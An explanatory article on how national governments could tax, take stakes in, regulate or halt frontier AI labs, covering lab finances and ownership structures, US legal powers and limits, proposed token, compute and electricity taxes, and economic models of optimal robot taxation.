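# How national governments could tax, take over, restrict or halt frontier AI labs

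## What is a frontier AI lab, and which of its parts can a government act on?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Only a handful exist, and most of the leading ones are American. As of December 2026, the leading labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm. Their models write software, handle office work and assist in scientific research.

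Governments have begun to consider how they could tax frontier AI labs, buy stakes in them, direct their work, take them over, restrict their products, or stop them from building stronger models. Nearly all of these tools are older than AI, and states have used them on banks, railways, arms makers and drug companies. Some are hard to apply to a lab because its most valuable possession is a computer file, other companies own much of its machinery, and it has made little profit so far.

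### How a lab makes and sells a model

To build a model, a lab first needs computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Nvidia designs most of these chips, though Google and others design their own. A large AI data centre holds many thousands of them and can draw as much electricity as a city.

The lab feeds the model huge amounts of text, code and images. The model predicts the next token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. After each batch of predictions, the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Weeks or months of this give the model its general knowledge. The lab then trains it further on good sample answers, human ratings and tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, until it follows instructions and can carry out long jobs.

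Training produces the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so most leading American labs guard the weights of their best models and sell only access. Consumers pay a subscription, while businesses connect their own software to the model and generally pay by the token. Other developers, including several of the strongest in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

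Anthropic's listing documents are the best public record of what a frontier AI lab earns and spends. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, mainly because it rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice and booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

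Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, far more than these sums and equal to about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The suppliers include Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX's AI business, which is a direct competitor. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculated that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If a government slows Anthropic's growth, the company's suppliers will therefore object as well.

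### The leading labs and their legal forms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest share offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

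Control of Anthropic is separate from financial ownership. According to Anthropic's registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), a body of financially disinterested trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

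OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. The foundation held 26% of the shares when the new structure took effect, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after cutting both figures because investors showed less interest than it had hoped for, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

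The other large American labs are part of bigger companies. SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 and went public in June. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put his share of the votes at more than 82%. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to the listed company Alphabet, and Meta runs its AI work as a division. A government that wants to tax or seize one of these labs first has to decide which parts of the company count as the lab and which belong to its rocket, search or social media business. That decision is simpler for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not part of bigger companies.

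### Which parts a state can reach

Company taxes traditionally target profits, which are a poor target at present. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in about $33.2 billion and made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. Its results also depend heavily on what counts as profit. For the first half of the year, Rijo gives an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz points instead to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and attributes the net loss to an accounting rule that made the company revalue notes that convert into shares when its shares rose. OpenAI is further from profit. The Statesman's *Explained* cites internal projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and no profit until 2029.

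Sales are easier to find than profits. A lab already meters and bills what its customers use, so a tax office could charge a percentage of the bill or a fixed sum per token without having to establish whether the lab makes a profit.

Shares give a government a claim on a lab's future value. One per cent of Anthropic is worth $15 billion at its listing valuation. But shares in these labs carry much less control than shares in ordinary companies. Even an owner of every ordinary voting share in Anthropic would be outvoted by the founders' 50.1%, and nobody can outvote Musk at SpaceX. A government that wants control would have to negotiate special rights, change the law, or take over the company.

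If a government is a lab's customer, it can set terms for what it buys. It can also regulate the lab's contracts with others, especially with the companies that rent computing power to the lab.

Those companies matter because chips and electricity are the most physical part of the business. Data centres stand in known places, need permits and grid connections, and take years to build, so officials can count them and, if necessary, switch them off. A shortage of compute would also hurt a lab quickly. In its third quarter, Anthropic paid significantly more for capacity at short notice than under its multi-year agreements.

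A government could order a lab to hand over its model weights, guard them better or delete them, but a copy is identical to the original and can cross a border in hours. Once a developer has published the weights, no order to that developer can retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

Staff are harder for a government to control than machines. It can decide who gets visas and security clearances, and it can restrict the sharing of sensitive technology with foreign employees, but it cannot easily make researchers do good work for an owner they dislike.

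Finally, a government can require a lab to get approval before it releases a model to the public, as many governments do for medicines. The United States had no such general rule for AI in 2026.

Which of these parts a government can act on depends on where they are. France can tax a lab's sales to French customers or ban the product in France, but it cannot seize weights stored on a server in California. The US government can reach almost every part of the American labs, so it has options that few other governments have.

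### Four aims, and the tools that serve them

People who want the government to act on the labs often have different aims. Some want to raise money from AI and share it out. Others consider AI a strategic technology and want the state to command it, for defence or for advantage over rivals. Others want to protect jobs, or to prevent a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted attack on essential services or the loss of human control over AI systems. The labs' own statements add to the worry about catastrophe. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that its models might imminently speed up AI progress enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, and it declared the threshold met in a further amendment to its filing on 10 November.

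| Aim | Tools that serve it | Where the tools act |
|---|---|---|
| Raise and share money | Profits tax; token tax (a charge on the use of AI models, levied at sale); equity stake (ownership of part of a company's shares) | Profits, sales, shares |
| Command a strategic technology | Conditions in government contracts; compulsory orders for national defence; export controls; nationalisation (transfer of the whole company to the state) | Contracts, chips, weights, staff |
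| Protect jobs | Automation tax (a tax on machines or software that do work people would otherwise do); legal limits on replacing workers | Sales, and the employers who buy AI |
| Prevent catastrophe | Licensing (no training or release without prior permission); orders to withdraw a model; caps on compute; moratorium (a legal halt, for a set time or until a stated condition is met) | Release, chips, electricity, weights |

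Some of these tools conflict. A government that owns a tenth of a lab gains when the lab grows, and would lose a great deal of money if it ordered a halt. A token tax raises less revenue the more it protects jobs by discouraging AI use. Nationalisation might help a state control AI without making the models safer, since the state could race as hard as the previous owner.

### Where the power comes from

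In the United States, Congress can do the most. Only Congress can create a new federal tax, and a permanent licensing system would almost certainly need a statute too. Members have proposed measures as strong as a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work. But legislation is slow, and the executive branch has so far moved faster by using powers it already has.

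Congress delegated many of these powers decades ago and for other purposes. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require licences for the sale of sensitive technology abroad, and the department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Such powers allow the federal government to act suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, called that step chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

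Emergency powers go further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The act is poorly suited to purely domestic business.

The government needs no special authority to bargain as a customer. It can make a contract conditional on security measures or particular uses, and buy from another company if a lab refuses. Losing one buyer may not matter much to a company with Anthropic's revenue, but the government's decision to buy elsewhere can influence contractors who also want federal work.

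Governments and AI companies also put informal pressure on each other, which is harder to trace. In 2026 the White House drafted an executive order on testing frontier models, but President Trump postponed it after a telephone call from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, reported that Sacks had passed on the industry's fear that a "voluntary" review could become a licensing requirement in practice. Trump still signed an order in June, which invites developers to submit models to the government for classified testing and disclaims any licensing regime. The law professor J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. His objection is serious because a company that depends on the same government for contracts and export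 licences may not feel free to decline the invitation.

The remaining route is through the courts. A judge can order a company to stop an unlawful practice, pay damages or, in a competition case, sell part of its business. The prospect of a lawsuit is often enough. OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states and could have gone to court.

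### The main legal limits

Under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so seizing a lab would cost close to its market value. A rule that only lowers the company's value usually requires no payment, though judges decide case by case whether a restriction goes far enough to count as a taking.

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to requirements that officials approve a publication in advance. They have not settled how far this protection covers a model's output or its weights. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that requiring pre-approval of AI would invite officials to punish politically disfavoured companies, and that the risk is particularly high because AI can create expressive content.

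Due process entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before officials deprive it of property, unless an emergency justifies acting first and hearing the company afterwards. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can also set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or if the agency skipped a required step.

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. An agency that used an old statute to require licenses for all frontier models would immediately face a challenge on these grounds, though judges may defer more to the executive where it can show a threat to national security.

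## How could a government tax frontier AI, and what would each tax raise?

The US government gets most of its money from taxes on what people earn. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, personal income taxes supplied 51% of its $5.2 trillion in receipts, payroll taxes 33% and corporate income taxes 9%, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Payroll taxes fall almost entirely on wages, which are also the largest part of what the personal income tax covers. The corporate share fell to 6.5% in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

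If AI shifted income from workers to the owners of AI companies, the Treasury would collect less tax on that income, because it taxes owners' income more lightly than workers'. Nobody knows how large that shift will be. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the budget office found in 2024 that revenue could fall if AI pushed people out of work for good or into worse-paid jobs, but it did not rule out that new kinds of work would make up the loss.

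Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Oxford that argues for a tax on AI use, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. It gives the most that taxes on labour could raise, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how far taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when α is 40%, and 26% when α is 70%. The ceiling is zero when all income goes to owners of capital. Total federal receipts are now about 17% of output, so the ceiling would severely limit revenue only after a very large shift of income toward owners of capital.

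### One lab under seven taxes

Suppose a lab sells $40 billion of AI services a year and spends $45 billion, including $25 billion on compute. A fifth of its sales are to consumers and the rest are to businesses. Its data centres draw two gigawatts around the clock, and customers in one European country spend $2 billion a year with it. The revenue estimates below assume that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the tax.

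| Tax | What officials measure | Who pays first | Raised in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits tax at 21%, the US federal rate | Sales minus allowed costs | The lab | Nothing |
| Excess profits tax at any rate | Profit above a "normal" return | The lab | Nothing |
| 3% levy on all sales | Customers' bills | The lab | $1.2 billion |
| 3% levy on sales to consumers only | Private customers' bills | The lab | $240 million |
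| 3% levy on data-centre revenue | Payments for compute | The data-centre operator | $750 million |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Electricity use | The data-centre operator | $175 million |
| 3% digital services tax in the European country | Sales to users there | The lab | $60 million |

Even $1.2 billion is tiny compared with federal receipts, which reached $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026 according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). If Anthropic's actual third-quarter sales continued at the same rate for a year, a 3% levy on them would raise about $2 billion. The levy would replace a tenth of payroll taxes only if AI sales reached $5.8 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the American economy.

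In *Tax the Bots*, Andrew Yang wants the government to "stop taxing labor" and tax AI instead, and says that a 3% levy could raise billions very quickly. The levy could raise billions, but at present sales it would cover almost none of the $1,000 a month for every adult that Yang promised when he ran for president in 2020. That payment would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

### Company profits

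A profits tax needs no new law, but the lab in the example lost $5 billion and owes nothing. It can also carry the loss forward, so if it made a profit of $10 billion the following year, it would pay tax on only $5 billion.

Companies can also deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. This rule, called bonus depreciation, matters a great deal to companies building data centres. CBO attributes part of a $78 billion fall in corporate tax revenue in 2025 to larger investment deductions that Congress passed that July. Democratic senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to end bonus depreciation for data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, who would rather keep the deduction and tax the resulting profits.

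Shareholders ultimately bear most of a profits tax, although official US estimates assign a minority share to workers through lower pay. Avoidance is a familiar problem, because a lab can transfer ownership of its code and model weights to an affiliate in a low-tax country and then pay that affiliate to use them.

The global minimum tax is the main international defence against this. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a multinational pays 9% in one country, another country where it operates can collect the missing six percentage points. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. The G7 then agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from these top-up charges by other countries, and the wider group of countries adopted the exemption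 in January 2026. A country can still apply its own 15% minimum to an American lab's local subsidiary, as Ireland does. These taxes raise nothing from a company that makes no profit.

The owners of a loss-making lab can still become very rich, as Anthropic's listing showed. Under US law, they owe no capital gains tax until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never owe it on gains made before the death. According to Leddy, the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy recommended taxing at least some AI wealth as it builds up or when it passes to heirs. Such a reform would cover far more than AI, but it would reach the largest financial gains the labs have produced so far.

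### Profits above normal

An excess profits tax leaves a company its normal return and takes a large part of any profit above it. The United States used such taxes in both world wars and again during the Korean War, when voters resented companies that grew rich on military orders. From 1940 a company could define its normal profit as either roughly its average earnings in 1936–39 or a set percentage of its invested capital. By 1944 the rate on profit above that level was 95%, although an overall ceiling and a partial refund after the war reduced what companies paid. At its peak the tax raised more than the ordinary corporate income tax.

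The tax also caused problems. A company that kept only five cents of an extra dollar had little reason to control its costs, and tens of thousands of companies applied for relief, arguing that their pre-war earnings had been unusually low. Congress repealed the tax in 1945.

Both measures would work badly for a frontier lab. It has no ordinary years to average, and it has spent much of its investors' money on rented compute and salaries, which accountants mostly treat as running costs rather than capital. But the tax could raise a lot if labs become profitable. A lab that earned $30 billion on $100 billion of recognised capital, with a normal return of 8%, would have $22 billion of excess profit and owe $11 billion at a 50% rate. The owners would bear most of that, because a tax on excess profit gives a company little reason to change its prices.

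Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in a January 2026 essay. According to Fortune (2026), he suggested a progressive tax that could be either general or aimed at AI companies' outsize profits. He warned billionaires that if they opposed it, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

### A levy on sales or tokens

In 2025 Amodei suggested that the federal government take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. He said this was against his own economic interest but "a reasonable solution to the problem", according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax to pay for long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, but it gives no rate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered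 when Fortune asked whether they supported the AI taxes proposed in Congress.

A sales levy is due whether or not a lab makes a profit, so it can seriously damage a lab with thin margins. The 3% levy would increase the example lab's loss from $5 billion to $6.2 billion. If the lab cut its costs to $39 billion, the levy would exceed its $1 billion profit. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, raises this objection to a similar levy on data centres.

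The lab will try to pass the levy on to its customers. This is easier if all its rivals pay too, and harder if customers can switch to a free open-weight model. Irwin and colleagues do not estimate how labs and customers would split the cost, and ask economists to model it.

Several Americans outside the labs have proposed levies of this kind:

- Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants a 10% surcharge on token bills, with the money reserved for displaced workers. The AI Daily Brief notes that this roughly matches what employers pay in payroll tax.
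- Mark Cuban, the investor, estimated that his version would raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Cryptonewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. A 3% levy would need $333 billion of annual sales to match that.
- Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, drafted a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, as Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*, reports. "Non-deductible" means that a company could not subtract the tax when it calculates its taxable profit.

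The most detailed bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced in August 2026. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, a company would owe either 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of what it receives for AI services, including certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise once unemployment passes 5%, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work.

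In a New York Times interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the double test stops companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". At the starting rates, the token calculation would give the larger bill only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. That could happen at a company that gives away a lot of AI or uses it heavily in its own products. For a lab that sells nearly everything at market price, the tax amounts to a 3% levy on sales. The revenue would pay for public jobs in fields such as housing and child care. Supporters consider it an advantage that the programme will be small if AI sales stay modest and unemployment stays low.

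Other designs charge a fixed sum per token. A charge of $0.10 per million tokens is 1% of a $10 price and 10% of a $1 price. AI of any given quality has become much cheaper year after year, so the charge would become a larger share of the price even if the government never raised it. It would also be a smaller share of the price for the most expensive frontier models than for small, cheap ones, which is the opposite of what a government worried about the frontier would want. A percentage levy avoids both problems, but it raises less as prices fall unless people use correspondingly more AI.

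### How officials would check a token tax

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens at a percentage of their price. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the provider pays the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final use and only to companies above a revenue threshold, and the money would go to the country where the customer is billed.

A tax office could add up a lab's invoices, as it does for a sales tax. Irwin and colleagues also want a check on the tokens, because outsiders cannot see how a model produced its answer. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, a lab can bill for an expensive model while running a cheap one, and many models produce long hidden reasoning before they reply.

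Under Irwin and colleagues' scheme, the cloud company that runs the model would check the lab's reported token count in up to three steps. The company would first compare the count with its own logs, without looking inside the model (a black-box audit). If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, the lab would have to let outside auditors examine the process that generates the model's answers (a white-box audit), which labs would resist because it exposes trade secrets.

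The paper presents enforceability as one of the token tax's two main advantages, but says nobody has solved the black-box audit or the standard charge. For now, every disputed case would need a white-box audit. The cloud company may not be a neutral checker, because Google runs its own models on its own machines and SpaceX would have to log its rival Anthropic's business token by token.

The other claimed advantage of a token tax is that it taxes AI where people use it. A lab could not avoid the tax by moving its patents to Bermuda, because its customers would stay where they are, and countries without a lab of their own could still collect. This is correct, but other taxes do it too. European countries already charge value-added tax on a chatbot subscription where the subscriber lives, and foreign sellers have to collect it.

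Privately run models are a more serious difficulty. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips buys no tokens and receives no invoice. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, neither of which exists. Cuban would leave such use untaxed. Casar's bill would tax a company that deploys an open-weight model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An inspector would then have to establish why the company installed the model, and few companies will volunteer that they did so to cut staff. Any token tax that exempts private use also gives large customers a reason to leave the frontier labs for open-weight models.

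Economists also object that a token tax falls on other firms' inputs. When a hospital buys AI to process its records, the tax raises its costs whether or not it makes a profit, and a supplier that builds AI into its own product may pass the charge on through a chain of sales. Irwin and colleagues avoid this by exempting business customers, just as businesses can reclaim value-added tax. But the exemption removes most of the revenue from a lab like Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. It also exempts companies that replace their clerks with AI, which is the case that motivates the tax.

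Casar would tax business use of AI and accept the distortion. When the New York Times put the economists' objection to him, he replied that AI sales would grow as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. He makes a reasonable point about when the revenue would arrive, but he does not answer the objection about efficiency. Economists disagree about whether discouraging automation is a benefit in itself, which is the main question in the debate over robot taxes.

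### Chips, computing power and electricity

A compute tax could apply to chip purchases, the calculations chips perform, or data centres' revenue. In January 2026 the Trump administration put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those bound for American data centres.

A compute tax raises less from the same work as models become more efficient. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the calculations needed, the compute tax halves too, although the website is worth as much as before and a token tax would stay the same. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that a tax on training would discourage the work that makes models better. Like a token tax, a compute tax raises less money the more it slows AI.

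Wyden's plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would charge data-centre operators a "low single-digit" percentage of gross receipts. Much of this revenue never appears on an invoice, because a company such as Google supplies computing power to itself. For the largest operators and customers, the Treasury would therefore calculate a minimum figure from the cost of buildings, equipment, wages and electricity plus a profit margin, and tax that figure if it exceeded actual receipts. The plan would also tax payments from American customers to data centres in orbit. It does not settle how to treat data centres in other countries, which companies are much more likely to use to avoid the tax.

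Electricity is the easiest tax base to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity, and projected that it would raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is what a government laboratory estimated American data centres used in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an energy tax that charges the largest operators most, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*.

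Operators would pay these taxes first and pass them on to the labs as contracts came up for renewal. The labs would then try to charge their users more. An electricity tax would also fall on computers that stream films or process bank payments. Operators could reduce the tax by using more efficient chips or, if the law taxed only electricity bought from the grid, by building their own power plants.

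States could raise similar sums by ending tax breaks. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). That is more than Salinas expects from the whole country. The Texas Tribune reported that Texas will forgo at least $3.1 billion over two years.

### Taxing foreign labs where their users are

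Countries without a leading lab have little AI profit or computing power to tax, but they do have users. Several already impose digital services taxes, which take a percentage of a large technology company's revenue from people in the country. France charges 3% and Britain 2%. These taxes were designed for search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so they largely miss chatbot subscriptions and paid access to models. To reach the labs, a government would have to extend the tax to these services. The revenue is modest. Britain's tax raised roughly £800 million in 2024–25. Companies often pass the tax on to local customers, as Google did when it added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain.

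Most of the companies that pay are American, and the US government treats the taxes as discrimination. Canada abandoned its 3% tax in June 2025, hours before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened to impose new tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries that kept such taxes. The export limits would especially hurt a country that hoped to build its own AI industry.

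Trump can no longer use emergency powers to impose tariffs. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed that way, and BNN Bloomberg put the resulting refunds at $145 billion. He can still use other tariff laws, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs once an investigation finds that a foreign practice discriminates against American business. His first administration used it to prepare 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods in response to France's tax, then suspended them.

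Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries could resist this pressure by adopting a token tax together, citing the European Union, which passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. The comparison is limited because those laws needed only a large majority of member states, while an EU-wide tax needs all of them to agree. A proposed European digital services tax failed in 2019 because a few governments opposed it.

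## Should machines that replace workers be taxed?

Bill Gates proposed in 2017 that governments tax robots that take people's jobs, to replace the tax those workers had paid. Other supporters of an automation tax mainly hope it would slow the replacement of workers or hold up the wages of people who compete with machines. Most economists who have modelled the idea find that the best rate is low or zero, but their data come mainly from industrial robots, and some of their reasoning weakens if AI can do skilled office work too.

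### Why economists usually leave machines alone

The standard objection to taxing machines rests on the production efficiency theorem, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. The theorem implies that a government should tax what people earn or spend, not what businesses buy for production. A tax on machines leads companies to make the same goods more wastefully, so there is less to share out. Under the theorem's assumptions, the government could achieve the same redistribution without that waste by taxing people instead.

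Formally, consumers face a set of prices q and producers face a different set, with taxes making up the difference. People's welfare V depends only on q. At those prices they want to buy x(q), after subtracting the labour they supply, and the government needs g for public services. It chooses q to

maximise V(q), subject to x(q) + g ∈ F

where F is the set of everything the economy can produce. The theorem states that the best choice lies on the edge of F, where producing more of one thing means producing less of another. Suppose it lay inside. The government could then slightly cut the tax on something everybody buys. People would be better off, and the economy could still produce what they wanted, so the original choice was not the best one.

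Suppose a machine costs c to make and adds v to output. It is efficient for companies to keep buying machines until v = c. If the government taxes machines at a rate t, companies stop at v = (1 + t)c, so they don't buy some machines that would have added more to output than they cost to make.

The proof assumes competitive markets, no side effects on third parties, and no pure profits that escape tax. It also assumes that the government can tax every good and every kind of labour at its own rate. As *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) points out, this would mean taxing two people with the same income differently because of their occupations, which real income taxes do not do.

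A single income tax for everyone does not by itself justify taxing machines. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that the best tax system still keeps production efficient if workers are perfect substitutes, meaning that one engineer always does the work of, say, three clerks. A machine tax then cannot change their relative pay. But if machines replace clerks and help engineers, the tax narrows the pay gap between them, and Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this can be worth some lost output.

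### A tax that ends when older workers retire

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles turned this exception into a model of the American economy. "Routine" workers do tasks that robots can also do, while "non-routine" workers become more productive when there are more robots. In the version that best fits US data, output is

Y = A(X + R)^(1−α) · N^α

where A is overall productivity, X is the number of robots, R and N are the hours of routine and non-routine work, and α is non-routine workers' share of output, which the economists put at 0.48. As long as companies use both robots and routine workers, the routine wage equals the price of a robot including tax:

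routine wage = (1 + t)c

A 5% robot tax therefore raises routine workers' wages by 5%. It lowers non-routine workers' wages by about the same percentage, because they have fewer robots to work with.

The government could instead help routine workers through the income tax, but it sees only what people earn, not what they could earn. If it is generous to people on a clerk's income, an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn the same as a clerk and receive the same help. A robot tax narrows the gap between their wages, so the engineer has to work more hours to match a clerk's income. This makes doing so less attractive, which lets the government be more generous. A very small tax barely reduces output, because the last robot a company buys barely covers its cost. The best rate is therefore above zero while some routine workers still have jobs and the government wants to help them this way.

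In the full model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. Guerreiro and colleagues calculate that the best tax rate on robots is 5.1% for the decade from 2018, 2.2% for the next, 0.6% for the one after, and then zero. The tax ends because the workers who trained for the old jobs retire, and continuing to help routine workers so generously would discourage young people from training for better jobs. Existing taxes on equipment already amounted to a robot tax of about 1.8%.

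The overall benefit is small, equivalent to raising everyone's consumption by 0.21%. Older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, while non-routine workers of the same generations lose about as much. The timetable is also hard to keep to, because any later government will again find older workers who cannot retrain and be tempted to bring the tax back for them.

The assumption that the young can move into work that machines make more valuable is weak for AI, because models that write software and draft documents compete with the workers who do those jobs. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models this case and finds that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Uwe Thuemmel's research also supports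 taxing later, with subsidies while automation is new and a tax once machines are cheap and inequality has widened.

### A rate based on measured wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid having to model who does which task. Their formula needs only the measured effect of robots on wages, along with some facts about taxes and work:

t = ∫ m(z) · [x(z)/S] · [a/(1 + b)] · g(z) dz

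The position z runs from the lowest-paid worker (0) to the highest-paid (1). At each position, m is the income tax rate on an extra dollar and x is earnings. S is total spending on robots. Both a and b measure how much more people work when their pay rises by 1%, but only b includes the effect of being richer. The percentage by which the wage gap between neighbouring positions widens when the number of robots rises by 1% is g.

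When an extra robot widens these wage gaps, the government can adjust the income tax to restore everyone's standard of living, but people then work less and the government collects less income tax. The integral adds up this lost revenue across all workers, and whoever buys the robot pays the total as a robot tax. If robots raised every wage by the same percentage, the best robot tax would be zero.

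Costinot and Werning calculated a tax rate for robots from estimates of how industrial robots changed American wages between 1990 and 2007. In their April 2022 manuscript, the rate is 4.3%, or between 3.8% and 6.4% under other assumptions. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), the university's announcement of the published paper, gives a range of 1% to 3.7%. Werning told Dizikes that people who imagine a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

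None of these rates is for AI. American workers earned 245 times what companies spent on robots, so the formula spreads the effect on wages over relatively little spending, which raises the rate. Chinese imports had a similar effect on wages, but the United States spent far more on them, so the formula gives a tariff of only 0.07%. As spending on AI grows, the best tax rate on it would likewise fall unless its effect on wage gaps grew just as fast.

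Supporters of a robot tax could reply that Congress will not fix the income tax, so they need another tool. Costinot and Werning tested this in a simulation of a simple economy. If the government can also reform the income tax, the best machine tax is between zero and 5.4%, however much the government cares about the poor. If the income tax is stuck at 27%, the best policy ranges from an 11% machine subsidy to a 126% machine tax, depending on how much the government cares about the poor. A 2019 draft by Guerreiro and colleagues likewise found rates of up to 30% when the income tax could take only a simple form. But in Costinot and Werning's simulation, even the best machine tax achieves very little compared with reforming the income tax.

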